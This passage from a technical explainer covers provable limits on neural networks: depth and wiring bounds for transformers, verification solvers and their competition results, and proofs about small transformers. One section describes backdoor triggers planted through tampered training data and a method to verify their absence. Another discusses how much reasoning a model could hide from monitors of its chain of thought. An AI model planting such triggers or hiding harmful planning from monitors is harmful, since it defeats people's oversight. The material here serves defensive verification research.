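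Suppose first that the model never connects nodes in separate parts of any graph. Assume that before some layer, each token has positive entries only for nodes within distance $r$. Token $i$ gives token $k$ a positive score only if $W$ links a positive entry in $i$'s list to one in $k$'s list. Those entries must be for the same node $a$, because if they were for different nodes, the same weight would create a false connection in a graph where those nodes are in separate parts. So $i$ and $k$ are both within $r$ of $a$. Token $i$ then copies $k$'s list, which covers nodes within $r$ of $k$, so its own list now reaches at most $r + r + r = 3r$. The lists start with a reach of 1, so after $L$ layers they reach at most $3^L$. The model therefore wrongly answers "not connected" for two connected nodes at distance $3^L+1$.

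If a false connection occurs on some graph, one can trace back which entries made the score positive, using at most $4 \cdot 3^{L-1}$ nodes. One can then build a new graph that keeps only the edges the trace needs, with $u$ and $v$ still in separate parts, and join $3^L+2$ of the remaining nodes into a chain. The chain gives the graph a diameter of $3^L+1$, and the false connection remains because nothing can cancel it. For two layers, the trace needs up to 12 nodes and the chain needs 11, which explains the 23.

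The proof depends heavily on the simplifications, because negative weights could cancel a false connection and softmax would give every token a positive share of attention, even unconnected ones. Ye and colleagues also trained simplified models with two and three layers, which reached 99% accuracy only on pairs within the limit. They report the same pattern in standard transformers, but the theorem does not cover those.

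Even where it applies, this kind of theorem only weakly supports a claim that a model cannot do something. It proves that the model makes at least one mistake. Someone worried about a dangerous ability would want a proof that the model nearly always fails.

### One layer and low rank

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can perform induction, the kind of copying in the "Aunt Sally" example, on every input of length $n$ only if $hmp$ grows at least in proportion to $n$. Here $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the embedding dimension and $p$ the number of bits of precision. The theorem allows any embedding, any position encoding and any function after the attention layer, so adding an MLP there does not remove this requirement.

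The proof uses inputs in which $k$ arbitrary bits alternate with markers and a question mark comes last. One marker is also a question mark, and the model must output the bit after it. At the last position, each head reduces the $k$ bits to one weighted average and one total weight, which together take up roughly $mp$ bits. This summary doesn't depend on which marker is the question mark. One could therefore recover any of the $k$ bits from the same summaries by moving the question mark, so the summaries from all the heads must together contain at least $k$ bits.

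With two layers, a constant number of heads and dimensions is enough, and the precision need only grow like $\log n$. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) lists a similar one-layer limit for checking whether brackets match. *InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proves one for finding the smallest value over all pairs of positions. To keep the error within $\varepsilon$, two layers need a number of parameters proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, while one layer needs a power of $1/\varepsilon$ whose exponent grows with the length of the input.

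These results rule out little for models of realistic size. For one layer of GPT-2 Small with 16-bit numbers, $hmp$ is $12 \times 768 \times 16 = 147{,}456$. The theorem therefore rules out induction only for inputs of at least several hundred thousand tokens, but GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024.

The gap is far larger for deeper models. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit for several layers that does not rely on an unproved conjecture. In their task, the prompt contains a series of lookup tables, and the result of each lookup determines where to look in the next table. The table needed last comes first in the prompt, so the causal mask prevents its tokens from using the results of earlier lookups. An $L$-layer model fails if heads × head dimension × precision is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $n$ is the prompt length, but a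 tiny model with $L+1$ layers can succeed. For a two-layer model with a single 64-dimensional head and 16-bit numbers, the limit applies only if the prompt has at least about $10^{770}$ tokens.

The rank of the attention heads can limit what a model can compute, even on short inputs. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, study the task of finding which of several points on a sphere is closest to a query. One head whose query and key matrices have full rank can do this to any accuracy. Each head of lower rank $r$ uses only an $r$-dimensional projection of the points, and Amsel and colleagues prove that a huge number of such heads may be necessary.

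Amsel and colleagues' theorem concerns the average squared error of a single attention layer with two perpendicular points drawn at random. It lets each head compute its attention from the projection in any way. For 768 dimensions and heads of rank 64, an error below about 1/769 requires around $2^{470}$ heads, up to unspecified constants. This limit applies to average performance, so it is stronger than showing that one bad input exists. But with a second, non-linear layer, a manageable number of heads is enough for short inputs. They conjecture that long inputs need full rank.

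### Writing out the steps

A model can get past the limits of a single pass by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the next input, so the first layer can use a result from the last. Chen and colleagues show that a one-layer model can follow their lookup tables if it writes down each result. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a one-layer model also follows a path through a graph one node at a time.

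A forward pass is a circuit whose depth does not grow with the input, and so is any fixed number of passes. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that such circuits can reach on it. For the task of multiplying a long sequence of elements from a group of 60 permutations, the ceiling is 1 in 60, the same as guessing. A limit like this would be useful in a safety argument because it means that the model nearly always fails. However, it holds only for sufficiently long inputs, and limits based on these circuits generally depend on unproved conjectures.

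In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers that wrote the running product after each element solved problems of every length tested, up to 128. Erasing this chain before the answer reduced their accuracy to chance. On two sets of mathematics problems, where nobody knows the ceiling, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open-weight reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points.

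The limits therefore still apply to a chain of thought with a fixed number of steps. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), even a model that takes a number of steps proportional to $\log n$ can be described by the same class of circuits as a single pass. Some theorems also give a minimum length for the chain. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones takes a number of steps at least proportional to the string's length. Multiplication and finding a median have the same minimum. A cap on output length could therefore, in principle, rule out these tasks on long enough inputs, but the proofs assume that each head attends to exactly one position, which real heads do not.

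The counting bound still holds in full if decoding is deterministic. Every token in the chain is then a function of the weights and the prompt, so a longer chain cannot add data that is in neither.

Depth also limits how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing it down. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation without an interpretable intermediate step. They computed upper bounds on it for Google's Gemma 3 models and released a program that computes such bounds for arbitrary networks.

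Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a step as interpretable if, roughly, it is a token whose meaning the model learned by imitating human-readable material. Under this definition, the opaque serial depth of open-weight models mostly follows their number of layers and has grown slowly. It could grow enormously in designs that feed internal vectors back into the model instead of tokens. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computation depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

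An upper bound on this depth does not guarantee that anyone can understand the chain. Ordinary reinforcement learning may make the written reasoning illegible without changing the depth, because Sheffield and colleagues deliberately made their measure ignore such training. It is also unclear how much depth a model would need to plan something harmful without writing it down.

### Missing connections

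A model's wiring can completely rule out one unit's influence on another. In a graph of the wiring, an arrow runs from each unit to every unit it feeds directly. If no path of arrows leads from one unit to a second, the first cannot affect the second on any input. An ordinary graph search can check whether such a path exists, without multiplying any gains.

A causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones, so nothing at position 50 can change an activation at position 49. If a model has 12 layers and each token can attend to at most the previous 127 tokens in each layer, no information can travel more than $12 \times 127 = 1{,}524$ positions in one forward pass. Generating text can extend this range, because the model can copy information into new tokens before it falls out of reach.

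Within a position, ordinary training leaves almost no weight at exactly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained sparse models, similar to GPT-2, on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

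For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. At equal overall performance, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections.

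Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match leading ones. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

A zero weight proves that one direct connection is absent on every input. But a connection missing from a circuit may still exist in the model. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9. The model can still perform the task on its examples when the other units are frozen, but those units may matter on other inputs.

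Another of their circuits decides whether a list should end in one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. Knowing this, they correctly predicted that an extra bracket in an earlier comment would make the model answer wrongly. A proof that no other failures exist would have to cover the whole network.

Even with so few weights, the number of indirect routes grows quickly with depth. Suppose the residual stream has 2,000 entries, each MLP layer has 8,000 neurons, and one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, at random. Each entry then feeds about 8 neurons, and each neuron writes to about 2 entries. Even without attention, one entry can influence about 17 entries after one layer and about 90% of the stream after three. RMS normalization also links all entries through its scale factor. Trained connections are not random, so some parts of a sparse model may be better separated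 than this estimate suggests. But to prove that one part never influences another, a developer would probably have to design the pattern of zeros for that purpose.

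## How does formal verification prove that a small network never gives a certain output?

Limits from size, depth and wiring hold for every network with the same architecture, so they seldom settle whether one trained network ever gives a particular output. Formal verification addresses that question using the network's actual weights. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) state the problem in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* with two conditions, one for the input domain and one for the unsafe outputs. For example, the domain might be all versions of a photograph in which no pixel changes by more than 1%, and the unsafe outputs those in which "speed limit 80" scores higher than "stop".

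A solver treats the input as an unknown and the layers of the network as equations. Any common solution to the equations and the two conditions is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds on the whole region. Most of the equations are linear, and computers routinely solve linear systems with thousands of unknowns. The exception is the non-linear step, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0, s)$. A ReLU is active when $s$ is positive and inactive when it is negative.

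### One small network

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1, and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

Suppose that any $y$ above 2.5 is unsafe. Write $s_1 = x_1+x_2$ and $s_2 = x_1-x_2$ for the inputs of the two ReLUs.

Interval propagation, the simplest method, computes the range of possible values at each step of the network. Both $s_1$ and $s_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2, and $y$ is at most 4. This bound is sound but too loose to settle the question, because the method treats the two ReLUs as independent even though they share their inputs. They cannot both output 2, since $s_1$ reaches 2 only if $x_2 = 1$ and $s_2$ reaches 2 only if $x_2 = -1$.

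Linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs. Suppose a ReLU's input $s$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, and call its output $t$. The standard relaxation, which Gokavarapu and colleagues write out, replaces the equation $t = \max(0,s)$ with three inequalities:

$$t \ge 0, \qquad t \ge s, \qquad t \le \frac{u\,(s-l)}{u-l}.$$

On a graph, these three lines form a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU. With $l=-2$ and $u=2$, the last inequality becomes $t \le s/2 + 1$. Adding it up for both ReLUs gives

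$$y \le \frac{s_1+s_2}{2} + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, which interval propagation could not use. The bound is sound because the triangle contains every point the real ReLU can reach, and enlarging a set cannot lower its maximum. But the bound of 3 is still above 2.5. The relaxation reaches 3 at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, where each ReLU actually outputs 1 but the triangle allows 1.5.

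Exact methods consider the active and inactive cases separately. Within each case the network is linear, so its maximum is easy to find:

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | $y$ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | $x_1+x_2$ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | $x_1-x_2$ | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, which the network reaches whenever $x_1 = 1$. This proves that $y$ never exceeds 2.5.

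Two ReLUs have four combinations of active and inactive states, but 300 ReLUs have about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Branch and bound can avoid checking most of them by splitting on one ReLU at a time and relaxing the rest. In the example, if the first ReLU is inactive, then $y \le s_2/2 + 1 \le 2$, which closes this branch without splitting the second ReLU. If the first ReLU is active, the relaxation still gives a bound of 3, which is too loose, so the solver has to split the second ReLU. Both resulting cases have a bound of 2, so the proof needs three cases instead of four. In a large network, a good bound can close a branch while hundreds of ReLUs remain unsplit.

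Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. For the ReLUs in the example, the extra constraints are $t \le 2a$ and $t \le s + 2(1-a)$. Together with $t \ge 0$ and $t \ge s$, they force $t = s$ when $a = 1$ and $t = 0$ when $a = 0$. If $a$ can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints allow exactly the points in the triangle. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers instead use one part of the program to choose the cases and another to check the arithmetic within each case.

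A solver can also split the inputs. If it cuts the range of $x_2$ into four pieces of width 0.5, then on the piece from $c$ to $c+0.5$, $s_1$ is at most $1.5+c$ and $s_2$ is at most $1-c$. These bounds add up to 2.5 on every piece, so interval propagation now proves the property. Splitting works well when there are only a few inputs, but for a small image with 784 pixels, cutting every pixel's range in half once would give $2^{784}$ boxes.

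### Aircraft advisories, from 2017 to 2026

According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), earlier verification tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. The paper's own solver, also called Reluplex, handled networks with 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. These networks came from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had relied on a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which 45 small networks totaling under 3 megabytes could replace. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

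Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It gives each ReLU an input variable $s$ and an output variable $t$, and at first lets $t$ differ from $\max(0,s)$. It adjusts the variables until they satisfy the linear constraints, then repairs any ReLU whose two variables don't match. A repair may break a linear constraint, so the process repeats. Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases, active and inactive, only after five repairs of that ReLU have failed. It also keeps tightening the bounds on all variables, which often shows that only one case is possible for a ReLU. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the case for all the others.

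General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. On eight easy queries with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all of them, taking at most 93 seconds. The commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three, two SMT solvers solved two each, and two other SMT solvers solved none.

Katz and colleagues then tested ten properties that mattered for safety or consistency, and some proofs took days. One property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex correctly found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged this behavior acceptable. The networks are designed to favor repeating their previous advisory, even if that was a turn, and the property didn't account for this.

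The same networks are still a standard test, and the program α,β-CROWN now solves all of the usual 186 queries about them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give its run times, which exclude start-up:

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold (45 networks) | Proved for 41 in about 110 hours altogether, no answer for 4 | Proved for all 45, in about 2 seconds each |
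| If the vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn (1 network) | No answer | False: counterexample in under half a second |

Part of the improvement comes from running α,β-CROWN on a graphics processor. The rest comes from replacing the linear program solved for each branch with a faster way of computing bounds. α,β-CROWN puts one line above and one line below every ReLU, then substitutes these lines layer by layer until the bound on the output is a linear function of the inputs, such as $y \le x_1 + 2$. The maximum of such a function over a box is easy to compute, and a graphics processor can do this for many branches at once.

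The α stands for the slope of the lower line. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, $\max(0,s) \ge \alpha s$, so every slope in that range is sound. The program searches for the slopes that give the tightest bound. If it doesn't find them, the bound is looser but still valid.

The β accounts for the assumptions of a branch. Suppose a branch assumes $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ and the program needs an upper bound on $2x_1 + x_2$. The input ranges alone give 3. On this branch $x_1 + x_2$ is never positive, so subtracting $\beta(x_1+x_2)$ for any $\beta \ge 0$ cannot lower the quantity, and an upper bound on the result is also an upper bound on the original. With $\beta = 1$, the result is $x_1$, which is at most 1. The program searches for good values of β along with the slopes. For smaller networks, it can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver after using its own bounds to narrow the ranges.

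### What the best solvers can prove now

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 queries on 467 networks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Second place, with 3,108, went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University had created in two months with the coding tool Claude Code. A few of the benchmarks show how varied the queries are:

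| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | α,β-CROWN: proved / refuted / total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advisories in given kinds of encounter | 139 / 47 / 186 |
| Cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A controller's safety certificate is valid in every state | 6 / 6 / 12 |
| TLLVerifyBench | 17,000–67 million | 2 | The output stays on one side of a number | 20 / 12 / 32 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | An image keeps its label under small changes | 127 / 33 / 200 |
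| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | The same | 0 / 36 / 45 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | About 150,000 | The same | 18 / 0 / 18 |

A network's parameter count is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property for VGGNet16, by far the largest network in the table. But each of those proofs covers only altered versions of one photograph, and some let only a single pixel change. In such a small region, most ReLUs are either always active or always inactive, so few need splitting. The proofs that cover a network's whole input space are for networks with at most six inputs.

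How hard a property is to verify also depends on how the network computes its function. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's benchmark, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it has more undecided ReLUs but computes exactly the same outputs. Solvers then take longer to determine whether the property holds, even though the answer is the same as before.

Verification can fail even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. About 5% of the queries ended without an answer, and 14% did for one wide network. That network classified 85.4% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 60.3% both correct and stable under small changes. A narrower version classified 83.5% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 66.0% both correct and stable.

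Verification can also compare two networks, and Hadad and colleagues use this to test whether a circuit matches the full network. They feed the same input to the full network and to the circuit, with everything outside the circuit frozen, and treat the pair as one larger network. An output counts as unsafe if the two results differ by more than a tolerance $\delta$. Using α,β-CROWN on image classifiers, they found circuits that provably stay within the tolerance on a region of inputs. Circuits chosen by sampling could stop matching after tiny changes to the input. Such a proof could make other proofs easier. If the circuit scores a forbidden label more than $2\delta$ below some other label on every input in the region, the full network cannot choose the forbidden label there, because each score differs by at most $\delta$ between the two networks.

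### Wrong answers from solvers

A solver's algorithm may be sound on paper while its code has bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect:

| Program | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

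These figures include counterexamples that were missing or didn't work, which are less dangerous than false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

The figures may also be too low. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they usually don't know whether a property holds. They penalize a false "holds" answer only if another program finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT answered "holds" for all 200 queries, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. The benchmark's creators had removed most queries with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound solvers.

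SobolBox shows the problem more clearly because it is unsound by design. It samples many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and returns "holds" if it finds no violation. It returned "holds" 115 times on the ACAS Xu networks and was never penalized, so these results were apparently right even though none of them was proved.

Two of the benchmarks test soundness directly. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks. The other, SoundnessBench, hides counterexamples that the usual attacks are unlikely to find, and α,β-CROWN made its one error on it. Ladner and colleagues plan stricter soundness tests for future competitions.

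### Ruling out a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a network, for example by tampering with its training data. When the input contains a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of an image, the network outputs a label the attacker chose. Otherwise it works normally. Testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the tester doesn't know the trigger. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, developed a way to verify that no trigger of a given shape exists. The only earlier certification method they knew of required changes to training that greatly reduced accuracy.

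The triggers considered here replace a 3 × 3 pixel patch in MNIST images, which are handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. The nine pixels can have any values and the patch can be anywhere, but the attacker must use the same patch in the same place on every image. The method doesn't cover triggers that adapt to the image. It doesn't strictly cover smaller patches either, since they leave some of the nine pixels unchanged.

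The first part of the method takes a fixed set of images and a target label, and tries to prove that no trigger makes the network give that label to all of them. For each of the 676 possible positions, it goes through the following steps:

1. Take one image, let the nine pixels under the patch vary over their full range, and keep all the other pixels fixed.
2. Compute linear bounds on every neuron that hold for all values of the nine pixels. Pham and Sun use a relaxation called DeepPoly. This kind of calculation, which replaces exact values with sets that enclose them, is known as abstract interpretation.
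3. Write down the constraints that the nine pixels would have to satisfy for the target label to win. If the label cannot win on this image, rule out the position.
4. Otherwise, repeat this for the other images and combine the constraints, because a single patch has to satisfy them all.

If the combined constraints have no solution at any position, this proves, without statistics, that no such trigger exists for that set of images. If they do have a solution, it may exist only because the bounds are loose, so the program then searches for a real trigger.

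Pham and Sun ran this part on 51 untampered networks. Most had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and the largest had about 1,000 neurons per layer. They used the first 100 test images, leaving out any that a network misclassified or already gave the target label. Each network had ten target labels, making 510 tasks in total, and the method proved 455 of them, or 89%. Run times for the small networks ranged from 14 seconds to almost six hours.

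A proof of this kind rules out only a trigger that works on every image in the set, but a trigger that works on 95% of images would still be useful to an attacker. The second part of the method uses statistics to deal with such triggers. Suppose some trigger works on at least 90% of images. On a random batch of five images, it works on all five with a probability of at least $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. The first part could then prove at most 41% of such batches safe. If it proves clearly more than that, such a trigger probably doesn't exist.

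For one network with three layers of ten neurons and the target label 0, Pham and Sun reached this conclusion after testing 95 batches. That is the smallest number their settings allow, so the first part of the test must have proved all 95 safe. If a trigger with a 90% success rate existed, the chance of that result would be at most about $10^{-37}$. This is very strong evidence, but it depends on drawing the batches at random and applies only to images from the same collection of 10,000. It also does not rule out a trigger that works 85% of the time.

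Pham and Sun tried the full method on six of the networks. With batches of five and a success rate of 90%, it cleared three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. Lowering the success rate to 80% raises the share of batches that must pass from 41% to 67%, and more of the runs reached their time limit of two or ten hours. In one clean network, the program found triggers for the labels 2 and 5 that nobody had planted and that worked at least 80% of the time. The method tests whether a trigger exists, so a network may fail without having been attacked.

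### Checking a proof without trusting the solver

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. An answer of "holds" is harder to check because it may depend on thousands of cases and a large program that nobody has proved correct. To help with this, the solver can write a proof log, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check.

For the example network, the log would have to show that $y > 2.5$ is impossible. The three cases from branch and bound are enough:

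| Case | What $y$ satisfies | Input limits to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1 \le 0$ | $y \le \frac12 x_1 - \frac12 x_2 + 1$ | ½ of $x_1 \le 1$, ½ of $-x_2 \le 1$ | $y \le 2$ |
| $s_1 \ge 0$, $s_2 \le 0$ | $y = x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 \le 1$, $x_2 \le 1$ | $y \le 2$ |
| $s_1 \ge 0$, $s_2 \ge 0$ | $y = 2x_1$ | Twice $x_1 \le 1$ | $y \le 2$ |

The checker has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility, that the multipliers are all non-negative, and that the sums are right. The first case also uses the triangle relaxation, so the log must include a proof that $s_2$ lies between −2 and 2. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers or why it split on the first ReLU. The checker can also use exact fractions, whereas solvers generally use rounded numbers for speed.

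This approach works for larger networks because of Farkas' lemma. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, then some non-negative multiples of them add up to a contradiction, such as $0 \ge 0.5$. Once a solver has split enough ReLUs or relaxed the rest, each remaining case is a set of linear inequalities, so a short list of multipliers can prove that the case has no solution. In 2022, Omri Isac, Clark Barrett, Min Zhang and Guy Katz used this lemma to add proof logs to a simplex-based solver.

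On the ACAS Xu property that took 110 hours, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, an average of about 37,000 per network. A log for one network would therefore contain tens of thousands of cases, each with its own multipliers. But checking a case takes only additions and multiplications, with no search.

The checker is also a program and may have bugs, but it is so much simpler than a solver that someone can realistically prove it correct in a language such as Lean. With a verified checker, one would have to trust only the checker's correctness proof, the translation of the network and the property into inequalities, and the computer that runs the checker. It would no longer matter whether the solver is reliable, or whether a person or an AI wrote it. The competition doesn't require proof logs yet, but Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a longer-term goal.

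## How far do such proofs reach into transformers and language models?

Verification solvers treat a network as a list of equations, without using any explanation of how it works. Gross and colleagues instead worked out the mechanisms of small transformers first, then used them to shorten the proofs. For instance, if a model attends mostly to the largest number in a list, a proof may not have to check every combination of the smaller ones.

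### A transformer that picks the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-head transformers, each from a different random starting point, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models have a 32-dimensional residual stream and no normalization. On average, they were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

The model gives its answer at the last position. That answer depends on the head's QK map, its OV map, and the direct path from the last number to the logits. In the trained models, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The OV map then raises the logit of whatever number the head attends to, and the direct path has little effect.

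This split already makes a much shorter proof possible. Suppose the largest number in a list is $m$, and consider some wrong answer $r$. Let $w_i$ be the exponential of the attention score of the $i$-th number, $d_i$ how much more that number raises the logit of $r$ than the logit of $m$, and $e$ the same difference for the direct path. The wrong answer beats the right one if

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i} + e > 0, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \sum_i w_i\,(d_i + e) > 0.$$

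Once the last number is fixed, each term of the second sum depends on only one number in the list. The numbers other than the largest and the last can therefore do the most harm if they are all replaced by whichever has the largest term. If the model is still right after that, it is right on the original list. To cover the list 50, 12, 31, 20, it is enough to check lists such as 50, 12, 12, 20 and 50, 31, 31, 20, which contain at most three different numbers. (The order of the numbers has a small effect too, and the proof assumes the worst order.)

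There are about 87,000 ways to choose a largest number, a last number and a third one, compared with 16.8 million possible lists. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 34 million ($2^{25}$) operations, while running the model on every list takes about 140 trillion ($2^{47}$).

Their sub-cubic proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. As small numbers get little attention, these proofs take one worst case over all the numbers well below the maximum. If another number is too close to the maximum, they count the list as wrong without checking it. The table gives averages over the 151 models:

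| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 0.9992 (exact) |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 0.953 |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic, with simpler handling of sums | $2^{21}$ | 0.349 |
| Sub-cubic, QK map simplified | $2^{22}$ | 0.675 |
| The same, leftovers bounded by singular values only | $2^{22}$ | 0.284 |
| Sub-cubic, direct path simplified | $2^{21}$ | 0.633 |
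| The same, leftovers bounded by singular values only | $2^{21}$ | 0.0000034 |

The drop from 0.702 to 0.349 comes from a single trick. Proofs often involve minimizing a sum $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ without trying all combinations of $x$, $y$ and $z$. Minimizing the two parts separately is sound, but the two minima may use different values of $y$. Suppose $f$ is 5 when $y=1$ and −5 when $y=2$, while $g$ is −5 when $y=1$ and 5 when $y=2$, ±0.1 depending on $z$. The true minimum is −0.1, but the separate minima add up to −10.1. Moving the average of $g$ over $z$ into the first part makes that part 0 for both values of $y$ and leaves only ±0.1 in the second, so the bound becomes −0.1.

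The proof in the last row guarantees correct answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. It replaces the direct path with a simpler matrix and bounds the remainder by its largest singular value, the same tool that gives sound bounds for a single matrix. A singular value also counts changes that raise all the logits equally, but only differences between logits affect the answer. Bounding the largest difference within a row of the matrix instead gives an accuracy bound of 0.633.

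The approach works well on longer lists. Gross and colleagues also trained models on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, for which the cubic proof guaranteed 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% accuracy. For 20 numbers, the proof took less than two minutes, whereas running the model on every list would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. This is a real advance over testing, though the task is very simple and the head uses the same mechanism for any length.

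### Why small errors add up

A shorter proof usually gives a looser bound, because it replaces parts of the model with simpler ones and has to allow for the difference. The bound is tighter when the simplification is more accurate. Among proofs that treat the QK map as a single direction, Gross and colleagues got tighter bounds for models whose QK map was closer to a single direction.

The QK map is a product of four matrices (the embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding again), and multiplying them out takes much of the proof's computation. A proof that needs less computation would simplify each matrix separately, but the possible errors would then compound. Suppose each matrix has a main part of size 10 and a leftover of size 1. In the worst case, the product has size $11^4 = 14{,}641$, of which only $10^4 = 10{,}000$ comes from the main parts. The leftovers could add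 the other 4,641, or 46% as much as the main parts. In the real product, the second-largest gain is about 1/620 of the largest, or less than 0.2%.

When Gross and colleagues tried this, the bound on the leftovers was orders of magnitude larger than the leftovers, and the guarantee became trivial. The leftovers evidently don't reinforce one another much, but nobody has a short argument for why. The researchers suspect that in many cases no short human-readable explanation exists. In those cases, a proof has to either multiply out all the matrices or assume the worst case. Multiplying out four small matrices is feasible, but a deep network with non-linear steps has no single product to multiply out.

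### From 95% to "never"

The cubic proof fails to cover about 787,000 lists. The average model gets only about 13,000 lists wrong, so it answers most of the uncovered ones correctly.

Gross and colleagues bound accuracy, but their theorem allows any scoring function. To prove that a model never produces a forbidden output, one can score each input 1 if that output does not occur and 0 if it does. If there are $N$ equally likely inputs and the average score is proven to be at least $b$, the forbidden output occurs on at most $(1-b)N$ of them. Proving that it never occurs requires this number to be below 1, so for 16.8 million input lists, $b$ would have to exceed 0.99999994.

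Proving that a model never gives a particular output can be easier than proving that it is highly accurate. For example, a proof that a model never answers 63 when the list doesn't contain 63 would only have to show that, for every such list, some other logit is higher than the logit for 63. It wouldn't have to show that the model picks the right number.

The 95% is also more informative than an ordinary average, because the proof establishes which groups of inputs the model gets right. For lists of four numbers, running the model on the remaining 787,000 lists would therefore settle the question with about a twentieth of the computation that brute force needs. For lists of 20, about $1.5 \times 10^{35}$ would remain, which is too many to check.

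These guarantees hold for exact arithmetic, but real models and the program that computes the bound both use rounded numbers. Gross and colleagues explain that a complete proof would also need to bound the rounding error in each, and they leave this to future work. The errors are probably tiny here, but even one exception would make a claim of "never" false.

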